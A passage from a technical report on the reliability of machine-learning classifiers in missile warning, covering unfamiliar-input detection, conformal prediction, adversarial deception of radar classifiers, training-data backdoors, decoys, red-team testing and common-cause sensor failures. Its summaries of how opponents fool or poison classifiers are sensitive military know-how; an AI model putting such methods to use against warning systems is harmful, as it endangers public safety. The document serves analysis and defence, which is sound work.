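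Other detectors measure distance in *feature space*. Before computing the logits, a network describes each input with a list of numbers called features, φ(*x*). The Mahalanobis distance from an input to category *c* is:

*d* = (φ(*x*) − *μ*꜀)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − *μ*꜀)

Here *μ*꜀ is the category's average feature list, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the squared number of standard deviations from the average, so an input four standard deviations away has a distance of 16. The detector flags an input that is too far from even the nearest category.

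This method assumes that every category forms a cloud of the same shape. The *nearest-neighbour* method avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training examples, but it must store the features of every example. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that groups similar training examples and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in each group. One version of the score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside those ranges.

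Developers can also train several networks from different random starting values and measure how much they disagree:

*D* = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction), where *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p*

If two networks both give a launch a probability of 0.5, *D* is 0, because their outputs agree even though the case is ambiguous. If one gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, *D* reaches log 2, or about 0.69. The 50 networks that Rainey and colleagues trained must often have disagreed about the high-angle images, since their accuracy on those images varied so widely. But networks can also make the same error, as the AI weather models often did on record-breaking events.

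### Results on photographs

Researchers mostly report two measures. *AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. *FPR95* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Some researchers instead report the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

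The public benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates *near* inputs, which belong to new categories but resemble the training data in style, from *far* inputs, which also differ obviously in style. The table gives AUROC figures that Yahiaoui and colleagues compiled for one network design, ResNet-50, trained on photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Method | Obviously different photographs | Closely similar photographs |
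|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy score | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.2% | 71.1% |
| Bounding boxes, best version | 95.1% | 78.6% |
| SCALE | 96.5% | 81.4% |

SCALE, which rescales the network's internal signals before computing the energy score, did best on both kinds of photographs. Its FPR95 was 17% for obviously different photographs but 60% for very similar ones. Temperature scaling hardly helped with the similar photographs, raising the softmax result from 76.0% to 77.1%.

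A detection method that works well with one network may not work with another. ASH, a related method that removes some of a network's internal signals, had an AUROC of 95.7% with ResNet-50 on the obviously different photographs. With two newer network designs, its AUROC was 51.6% and 44.6%. Guessing would give about 50%.

Performance also depends on the type of image. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 methods on photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. The energy score had an AUROC of 33% on surgical video and 26% on images of wheat, so it usually rated unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Another method, which its developers tune with examples of unfamiliar inputs, averaged 98.4% on medical images but only 54.4% on the 1,000-category photographs. The researchers'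 own method, PRISM, combines features from early and late stages of the network and needs no unfamiliar examples. It had the highest overall average, 93.9%, and the next best method averaged 89.1%.

The two studies produced opposite rankings of the energy score and Mahalanobis distance, although both used ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 categories. In the table, the energy score beats Mahalanobis distance by at least 15 points, but Krumpl and colleagues report 41.7% for the energy score and 89.8% for Mahalanobis distance. They also included a group of even more different images, but this cannot explain the whole gap, because Mahalanobis distance would have needed an impossible 140% on that group to reach their average. The networks had probably been trained differently, so a developer cannot safely choose a detector from a published ranking.

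These tests also leave out two situations that matter in missile warning. The first is a known missile seen by a new satellite, which should still count as familiar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added "full-spectrum" tests for this, which mix altered images of known categories with images of unknown ones. The second is an unknown object that the system never picks out from the background. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the usual tests for systems that locate objects in images hide cases in which the system ignored an unknown object. Similarly, a detector placed after a clutter filter cannot flag a track that the filter has deleted.

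### Results on radar images

Rainey and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour detector on four of their radar networks, which they had trained on simulated vehicle images with heavy added noise. They set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of such images. The ranges below cover the four networks.

| Test images | Flagged | Correct among accepted images | Correct among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
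| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Measured, at similar angles | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Measured, at a much higher angle | 82–96% | 36–100% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of objects, or pure noise | 100% | – | – |

The detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise. It also flagged many clean simulated images because they lacked the noise in the training images, even though the networks identified them almost perfectly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that an image's difference from the training data is a poor indicator of whether the networks will misclassify it.

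The flags still carried some information about errors on the measured images at similar angles. On those 1,345 images, the most accurate of the four networks misidentified 172. Declining to classify any flagged image would have prevented 96 of those errors but also discarded 336 correct answers.

Those tests used only known types of vehicle, so the results do not show how often the detector would catch a new type. *GEPC* (2026) uses a different kind of radar test, in which empty sea counts as familiar and any ship counts as unfamiliar. That design suits missile warning in one respect, because harmless backgrounds are plentiful and attacks are rare. But a detector built this way would flag new harmless objects as readily as new missiles.

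Another approach is to let the classifier keep adapting to new conditions during use. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested four such methods on artificially degraded photographs. The methods had difficulty staying accurate on known categories while rejecting unknown ones. They also failed to exclude all unknown images from their updates, so an adapting classifier may learn from inputs it should reject.

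### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training method could solve this problem in general. The method sees only familiar examples. Detection is *learnable* across a set of situations if, as the examples accumulate, the method's error approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of those situations. The error combines two parts:

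*R* = (1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ

The overall error is *R* = (1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ, where *R*ᵢₙ is the error on familiar inputs, *R*ₒᵤₜ is the error on unfamiliar ones, and *α* is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires the lowest possible *R* to equal the same weighted sum of the lowest possible *R*ᵢₙ and the lowest possible *R*ₒᵤₜ. This means that a single rule must be able to do nearly as well as possible on both kinds of input.

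Overlap between the two kinds can make this impossible. Suppose familiar events have brightness values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and unfamiliar ones from 8 to 12. The range from 8 to 10 then contains 20% of the familiar events and half of the unfamiliar ones. A rule can avoid all errors on familiar events by accepting everything, or all errors on unfamiliar events by flagging everything, but no rule can do both. The best rule accepts events in the overlap if *α* is below 2/7 and flags them if it is above. Collecting more familiar examples does not help, because the training data contain no information about *α* or about where the unfamiliar events lie.

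Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because unfamiliar inputs might lie in any gap between the training examples, however small. Fang and colleagues show that standard fully connected networks can learn detection across all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but that offers little practical reassurance, because even a 10 by 10 pixel image with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

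The theorems are less restrictive when unfamiliar inputs are at least some minimum distance from familiar ones. Detection is then learnable with a suitable family of rules, and the nearest-neighbour method succeeds under some further conditions. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones may overlap with them, and Fang and colleagues do not settle when detecting such inputs is feasible. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for detectors judged by AUROC.

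Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that no single number of examples has to be enough for every situation. A lack of overlap is still not enough under this definition, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if there is also a minimum distance between the two kinds of input, or if the probabilities of either kind change smoothly from one input to the next. They suggest that real data may often have such properties, which would explain why detectors do well on benchmarks.

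These results concern whole sets of situations, so a particular detector may still work well on a particular new missile. But they mean that a detector can catch one kind of unfamiliar object and miss another. The assumption of a minimum distance is also doubtful in missile warning. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 alarmed the radar crew because its path resembled that of a known missile, and an opponent may design a missile to look familiar.

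### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer. It works with any classifier:

1. Take *n* labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For each, compute 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the true category.
2. Sort these values from low to high. For a permitted error rate *ε*, find the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and call it *q*.
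3. For a new input, include every category for which 1 minus the score is at most *q*.

With 999 examples and an error rate of 5%, *q* is the 950th value. If the new event comes from the same source as the examples, its value is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The same guarantee holds for a poor classifier, but the sets it returns are larger. A set that contains both "launch" and "harmless" amounts to declining to classify.

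The guarantee is an average over all events. With 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the sets could contain the right answer 95% of the time and still miss every launch. To prevent this, developers can calculate a separate *q* from launches alone, but they can't do the same for nuclear attacks. They need at least 99 launches for a useful 99% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%.

The guarantee also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new events together would not change the probability of the data. A new satellite or a change of season breaks this assumption. An unknown category causes a worse problem, because the correct label is not among the options.

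Reweighting can restore the guarantee after some kinds of shift. Each old example gets the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*)/*p*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*), which is how common such an input is now divided by how common it was before. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old tracks came from over snow, and half of the new ones do. Each snow track then gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the others gets about 0.5. The 1,000 weighted tracks are worth only about 40 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

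Developers need enough new data, labeled or not, to estimate the weights. A given signal must also be as likely to come from a launch as it was before. The old data must also cover every kind of input that now occurs. If nobody has ever recorded a motor like the new one, *p*ₒₗ𝒹 is zero for its signals, and no weight can make up for the missing data.

### What to do with a flag

If 20 of the 10,000 events in a year are unfamiliar, a detector that flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest would raise 19 useful flags and 499 needless ones, and miss one unfamiliar event. Operators would see about ten flags a week, 96% of them needless. At the clutter filter's volume of 78,000 events a year, the same 5% rate would produce about 11 needless flags a day.

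The example assumes better detection than SCALE achieved on closely similar photographs, where its error was 60%. At that error rate, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar events would miss 12 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. If the 60% is instead the error rate on familiar inputs, catching 19 of the 20 would mean needlessly flagging almost 6,000 familiar events.

A flag means only that the classifier's answer is unreliable, so the flag should not count as evidence for or against an attack. The system should withdraw that answer and handle the event as if the classifier were not there. A clutter filter should keep the track on the display. A program that identifies missile types should report "type unknown" next to the calculated flight path. An assessment program should drop its own conclusion and show officers the data from each sensor.

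Checking a flag that an input is unfamiliar takes time. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, 40% of false alarms about a nearby submarine remain unresolved at the deadline. If the check used one of the 3.25 minutes available, that share would rise to 53%. For an apparent ICBM attack, the same delay would raise the share only from 0.3% to 0.4%. A flag should therefore appear next to the sensor data while officers continue their normal checks, instead of starting a separate procedure that they must finish first.

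An opponent could also trigger flags deliberately with odd rockets, decoys or heat sources. If each flag takes 30 seconds to check, 100 of them would occupy one operator for 50 minutes, which is longer than an ICBM's flight. If the system discarded flagged events, the opponent could hide real missiles among them. If flags automatically raised the alert level, the opponent could raise it at will. A real attack might produce hundreds of flags even without deception, because nobody has recorded so many launches at once.

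Four rules would limit the damage:

- The system groups flags that are close together in time and place, so that operators can judge a salvo as one event.
- It ranks the groups by where the objects are heading.
- Each flag has a time limit. When it expires, the event continues through the chain marked "unclassified", and nobody discards it or raises the alert because of the flag alone.
- If flags arrive faster than operators can check them, the system withdraws the classifier's answers for all events from the affected sensor or region, and operators return to the procedures they would use without it.

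The last rule works only if operators still practise those procedures and the warning centre has enough staff to carry them out.

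## Testing against deliberate deception

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs offer little protection against an opponent who can make a missile look familiar. Zhou and colleagues group jamming and deliberate alterations with image noise and changes in a target's pose under the heading of robustness. Testers should treat the deliberate kinds separately, because an opponent searches for a classifier's weaknesses, whereas noise and weather vary independently of them.

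Suppose a classifier misjudges 1% of cases drawn at random. An opponent with a good copy of it can simulate 200 variants of a missile and keep any that the copy misjudges. If each variant has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The classifier's 99% accuracy on random cases therefore doesn't measure its reliability against an opponent who chooses which case to present.

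An ordinary test estimates the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), the error *L* that the classifier *f* makes on an input *x* whose true label is *y*. A test against deception estimates the average of a worst case:

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* in *Δ*

Here *δ* is a change to the input, and *Δ* is the set of changes the opponent can make. No classifier can withstand every change, because an opponent with unlimited power could replace a launch's signal with a cloud's. The result can therefore be interpreted only if the testers state what *Δ* contains.

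### Assumptions about the opponent

Researchers call a statement of these assumptions a *threat model*. It starts with the opponent's aim, which determines the errors that count. Hiding an attack requires a miss, and creating a false one requires a false alarm. For a clutter filter, hiding is the main danger. For a program that assesses attacks, a convincing false attack may be worse. The other three parts can range from mild to harsh:

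| | Mildest assumption | Harshest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Public facts about the sensors | A complete copy of the classifier and its threshold |
| Access | Only the opponent's own missiles and decoys | The training data or the software |
| Budget | One attempt, with no rehearsal | Unlimited simulated attempts and several flight tests |

Tests with a complete copy of the classifier are called *white-box*, and tests without one are called *black-box*. Anyone can send thousands of pictures to a commercial image classifier and read its answers, but a country that launches a missile does not see the score that a foreign warning system gave it. Its engineers would have to develop a deception on a substitute classifier and rely on it to work on the real one. Testers should still include the white-box case, because the classifier may not stay secret for its whole service life.

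Opponents can also learn from how people react. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025. Russian soldiers intercepted the call and came out to check a trench. Ukrainians watching from a drone learned from this that the Russians held the trench. A visible response to an odd launch could similarly reveal something about a warning system.

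### Older and newer means of deception

A decoy is an extra object that resembles a target, camouflage makes the target resemble something else, and jamming interferes with the sensor's signal. All three worked against people long before learned classifiers existed. An adversarial input exploits the rules a particular classifier has learned and may not fool a person.

Decoys and adversarial inputs can require different remedies. If a decoy produces exactly the same sensor signal as a warhead, no classifier can separate them using that sensor, and only a different measurement can help. An adversarial input usually leaves the distinguishing information in the data, so a better classifier might still find it.

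An attacker who corrupts the training data can damage a classifier before it enters service. The corrupted data can make the classifier less accurate in general, or train it to give a certain answer whenever a cue chosen by the attacker appears. Researchers call the second kind of damage a *backdoor*. It is hard to find because the classifier does well on every test that lacks the cue.

Rare classes are especially vulnerable to wrong labels. If 100,000 recorded tracks include 83 real launches, nine wrong labels among the launches affect more than a tenth of the launch examples but less than 0.01% of the data. People can check 83 labels by hand but not the other 99,917, so developers also need records of where each track came from and who has changed it. Even with perfect records, developers would still be learning about foreign missiles from launches that foreign governments chose to make.

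### A simulated attack on radar recognition

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates an opponent who places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle so that a radar classifier misidentifies its type. In earlier simulated attacks, the opponent knew the radar's exact viewing angle. SAIPAS searches for one arrangement that works from many angles.

The researchers trained five networks on the MSTAR vehicle images. On unaltered test images, the networks were 98.8% to 99.7% accurate. The researchers then measured the *fooling rate*, which is the share of correctly classified images that a network got wrong after the simulation added the reflectors. The table gives results for AConvNet, a network designed for radar images.

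| Simulated opponent | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors at random, radar's direction unknown | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors arranged by search, direction unknown | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors arranged by search, direction unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors arranged by search, direction unknown | 82.2% |
| One reflector arranged by search, direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector arranged by search, exact direction known | up to 99.2% |

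AConvNet would still identify about 92% of the images with four reflectors placed at random, but only about 31% with four placed by search. A tester who tried only random placements would have concluded that the reflectors hardly mattered. The 31% figure is less informative than it looks, because the researchers tested each arrangement only on the image they had used to design it.

The fooling rate also depended heavily on the search method. With the same number of trials, four methods reached rates between 35% and 64%, and further tuning of the best one raised its rate to 69.1%. A low fooling rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a robust classifier.

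Some of the effect carried over to other networks. Arrangements developed on AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Arrangements developed on the other networks were generally less effective against networks they weren't developed on. MobileNetV2 resisted best, regardless of which network the researchers used as a substitute for the target. Keeping a classifier secret may therefore help, but how much depends on which substitute the opponent chooses.

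These attacks were all simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues know of no physical demonstration of such an attack on a radar system. Their model leaves out radar shadows and repeated reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also assumes that the opponent knows the radar's specifications and can position everything precisely. The researchers had to choose how bright the reflectors would look, because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale. The networks were not trained on deceptive examples and had no "unknown" output, so the study does not show whether an unfamiliar-input detector would have flagged the altered images. The reflectors also did not hide the vehicle, because they were meant only to make the networks misidentify it.

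Attacks can be much weaker in physical tests than in simulation. *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (Zhu et al., 2021) tested a board designed to stop an infrared detector from finding the person carrying it. The board lowered the detector's average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, by 64% in simulation and by 34% in recorded video. A blank board of the same size, used as a control, lowered it by 30% and 15%, so almost half of the effect came from covering part of the person.

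### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) that Russian forces were painting vehicles in vivid stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures the classifier was trained on. He expects any one pattern to work only until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles.

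None of these reports measures how well the deception works. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analyst from RUSI, a London defence institute, says the camouflage's effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and how drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. People also still fly battlefield drones remotely, according to the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), so a pilot may recognise a truck that the software misses. A Ukrainian news report from November, UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026), describes false firing positions with mannequins meant to distract drones that use machine vision. It shows that Russian commanders think the trick is worth trying, but it doesn't establish whether the trick works.

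The evidence for decoy drones is better, but it concerns cost more than recognition. Maurin cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of some Russian drone swarms. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each and give a radar signature close to that of an armed drone, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Maurin calls the idea that they also fool automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because Maurin founded a company that makes decoys.

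Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* that wreckage gave the clearest evidence yet that American forces were using air-launched decoys in the 2026 war with Iran. Wreckage cannot show whether an Iranian radar crew or program mistook a decoy for an aircraft.

Each paint scheme works only briefly in Ukraine because drones can photograph painted trucks day after day, which lets developers retrain their classifiers. Developers of missile warning systems may not get that chance. An opponent could save a deception for a nuclear attack, and they would have no examples of it until the attack itself.

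### The dispute over warheads and decoys

The closest public evidence on deception in missile warning comes from missile defence. An ICBM's motors burn for three to five minutes, then the warhead coasts through space alongside spent stages, debris and perhaps decoys. On a flight from North Korea, it coasts for 20 to 30 minutes. Working out which object is the warhead is called *discrimination*. Lincoln Laboratory had begun its first study of decoys and other aids for getting past defences by 1960, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*.

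In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wrote a classified report on the problem. A summary published by the Federation of American Scientists says the Missile Defense Agency had a good record of interceptions, but "under conditions that often do not challenge the discrimination capabilities" of its system. JASON thought an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill could, in principle, field decoys that the defence could not handle at a reasonable cost.

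The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calls the problem of discriminating warheads from decoys unsolved. Of 20 intercept tests of the U.S. homeland missile defense system, 11 succeeded. When tests included decoys, the test designers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. In every successful test, the timing also ensured that the interceptor saw a sunlit target against a dark background.

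However, the 11 successes do not measure how well the system distinguishes warheads from decoys. An interceptor can fail because of a faulty part, or hit the warhead because the decoys were easy to reject.

The Missile Defense Agency disputes the critics' view. Its spokesperson says in Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022) that two tests since 2017 used ICBM targets with countermeasures, and that the interceptors identified and destroyed both warheads. The agency and its supporters also argue that outside studies rely on old data because the current data are classified, and that safety limits how realistic a test can be. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the physicists' study, replied that the study had used current information and everything needed for such general judgements.

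In its assessment for the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) finds that the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". But it also finds that tests and simulations have included too little variety in realistic countermeasures, jamming and the number of missiles arriving together. A fuller assessment is classified.

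Lockheed Martin claims more for a June 2025 test of its new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska than two government accounts do. DOT&E, which did not observe the test, writes that the radar acquired, tracked and reported an ICBM-like target. The Missile Defense Agency's account, by Hair (2025), in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, uses nearly the same words. Lockheed Martin's *An American Shield* (2025) says that the radar also "discriminated" the threat "in a complex environment". The government accounts neither support nor contradict that claim.

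Recent interceptions of Iranian missiles have not settled whether defences would work against ICBMs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* argues that success against shorter-range missiles is not evidence that they would. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), Lamb and Grego, the study's co-chair, extend the argument to the much larger defence that the United States is now planning.

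Both sides could be right about the tests, since countermeasures can be real and still simple. They mainly disagree about what opponents can build. The critics assume that a country able to build an ICBM can also build good decoys, but the defenders can point out that JASON itself thought much remained to be learned about whether such decoys would work in practice. The public record supports a claim that defenses can distinguish warheads from simple decoys, but it contains no measured rate for anything harder.

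This kind of decoy interferes less with detecting an attack than with judging its size. Satellites detect the missile before it releases any decoys, and a cloud of decoys still means that somebody has launched a missile. But a program that counts warheads or predicts what they will hit could be badly wrong.

### Adversarial training and its limits

Adversarial training brings the opponent's search into the training procedure. For each training example, a program looks for the change in *Δ* that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the error on the altered example. In symbols, it chooses the parameters *θ* that minimise the average of the worst case:

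min over *θ* of the average of [max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* in *Δ*]

Training takes several times as much computation because of the repeated searches, and the classifier usually becomes less accurate on unaltered inputs. The training also protects only against changes like those in *Δ*. A classifier that has learned to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when a new bright object appears.

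Progress has been slow even on small photographs. The best ordinary networks score close to 100% on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories, but attacks that change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range reduce their accuracy almost to zero. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under a standard set of these attacks. They predicted that larger networks and more data would raise this to a plateau of about 90%.

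### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

An attack test can miss the worst case, so some researchers prefer a mathematical guarantee. *Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p* under the noise and there are only two categories, no change smaller than *R* can alter it:

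*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. *R* is called the *certified radius*.

Suppose an image's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and *σ* is 0.25. If at least 99% of noisy copies give "launch", Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and *R* is 0.58. If only 90% do, *R* falls to 0.32. In practice, testers estimate a lower limit for *p* from a sample of perhaps a thousand or more copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. The guarantee is only that a change inside the radius won't alter the answer, even if that answer is wrong.

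A radius of 0.58 is small for a whole image, since it allows a uniform change of only 0.0058 to each of 10,000 pixels. An object that covers 100 pixels and raises the brightness of each by 0.5 makes a change of √(100 × 0.25), or 5, almost nine times the radius. The certificate does not cover such an object, even if anyone could see that it was harmless.

For a faint plume, the same radius is too large. If the plume is a single pixel 0.4 brighter than the sky, deleting it changes the image by only 0.4. A classifier with a certified radius of 0.58 around that image would also have to label the empty sky a launch. More noise would widen the radius for a given *p*, but it would also obscure the plume.

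Certified scores for photographs have improved. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified correct answers for 49% of test images in 1,000 categories at a radius of 0.5, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) raised that to 71%. Neither number predicts how well a plume classifier would do. For missile warning, a guarantee covering physical changes, such as a range of burn times and brightnesses, would be more useful than one covering changes to pixels.

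### Setting up and scoring a red team

A *red team* plays the opponent. JASON recommended that an independent agency run a test programme for missile countermeasures. As the American Physical Society points out, the Missile Defense Agency has little incentive to make its own tests harder, because each costs $200 million to $300 million and the agency says they also show other countries that its defences work. A classifier's developer would face similar pressure to keep tests easy, so the red team should report to whoever decides on the classifier's use, and the developer should not control the team's budget.

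The red team needs people who understand missiles and sensors as well as people who attack classifiers. DOT&E asks for simulated threats that testers can vary systematically, and for independent checks that the simulations represent current missiles. Both would help the team limit its tests to threats an opponent could build. The team should work on an isolated copy of the system, since in 1979 simulated attack data reached NORAD's live displays. It should also keep its successful methods secret.

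The test should run in three rounds with the same budget for each. In the first, the red team has only public information. In the second, it can train a substitute classifier on similar data. In the third, it has a complete copy of the classifier. If the red team does much better in the third round than in the second, that would mean the system's safety depends on keeping the classifier secret. The team should also plant corrupted records in a copy of the training data and count how many the developer's checks find.

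Testers should count a case as a failure if any permitted attempt fools the classifier. Suppose three methods fool it on 10%, 12% and 15% of cases. The average is about 12%, but if no two methods work on the same case, an opponent who can choose among them will succeed on 37%. Testers should report separately how often real attacks were hidden and how often false attacks were reported as real, along with the fooling rate for random changes of the same size. They should also state the effort behind each result, for example "2% of launches hidden after 10,000 simulated attempts with a complete copy of the classifier", because without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether a low fooling rate reflects a strong classifier or a weak red team.

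The strongest simulated deceptions then need testing on real sensors, where that is safe, because some will lose much of their effect outside simulation. After the developer repairs the classifier, the red team should test it again with new methods and some old ones that the team never disclosed. If the repaired classifier resists only the disclosed methods, the developer has trained it to recognise those particular methods.

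## Confirmation by independent sensors and human operators

Even if a classifier does well on unfamiliar and deceptive inputs, most of its attack alarms will be false because attacks are so rare. Warning systems therefore seek confirmation from a second kind of sensor and from the people on duty. That confirmation is less useful if the second check can go wrong for the same reason as the first.

### The arithmetic of a second sensor

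In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm had about a 0.1% chance of being real, or odds of 0.00099 to 1. Suppose a second sensor with a detection probability of 0.99 and a false-alarm probability of 0.001 examines the same event. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The new odds are 0.00099 × 990 = 0.98 to 1, a probability of about 50%.

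Now suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second sensor. After a false alarm from the first, the chance that the second also gives one is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

A second alarm now multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.1009, or 9.8. In the denominator, 0.1 comes from the shared cause and the rest from coincidence. The new odds are 0.0097 to 1, a probability of about 1%.

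Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. If *c* is the share of the first sensor's false alarms that have a shared cause, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ are the second sensor's detection and false-alarm probabilities, the second alarm multiplies the odds by:

*d*₂ / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*₂)

The table uses the same example, in which the first sensor gives about one false alarm a year. The crisis column assumes a 1% chance of attack during the month.

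| False alarms with a shared cause | Second alarm multiplies the odds by | Chance of attack after both alarms, peacetime | Chance of attack after both alarms, crisis | Average time between false alarms from both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 50% | 99% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 495 | 33% | 98% | 500 years |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 8% | 92% | 91 years |
| 1 in 10 | 9.8 | 1% | 54% | 10 years |
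| All | 0.99 | 0.1% | 11% | 1 year |

A more accurate second sensor helps little when some false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. Cutting the second sensor's false-alarm probability to 0.0001 raises the peacetime probability that a confirmed alarm is real from 50% to 91% if the sensors' errors are independent. If one in ten false alarms has a shared cause, that probability stays at about 1%.

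Marsh's 19,467-year estimate for accidental war under launch-under-attack also assumes independent errors. Marsh expects about one serious false alarm a year. If one in ten of these affected both sensors, both would report a false attack about once a decade.

Waiting for confirmation also means missing more attacks. If two independent sensors each detect 99% of attacks, an attack has only about a 98% chance of being detected by both, and an opponent who blinds one sensor can prevent confirmation. Some places may be covered by only one type of sensor. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction rates a type of sensor "green" if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. Infrared and radar could therefore both be rated green while their coverage overlaps in as little as half of the area.

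### Where shared causes come from

Infrared and radar share few physical causes of error. The main exception is a real rocket that is not part of an attack. A satellite that saw the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 would have confirmed the radar crew's report of a launch, and both sensors would have been right. For a program that assesses attacks, *c* is close to 1 for such events, and only the flight path, an advance notice or other intelligence can correct the error.

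Other shared causes of error arise after the sensors have collected their data. The simulated attack of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980 put false data on displays that were supposed to summarise everything the sensors had seen. Hayes warns that a fault or cyberattack in the infrared satellites or their ground stations could affect theatre and strategic warning at once, so agreement between those two systems is weak confirmation. "Stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites view one missile from different angles, is also weak confirmation because both satellites rely on the same physics and processing. It does locate the missile more accurately, and it could expose a reflection visible from only one direction.

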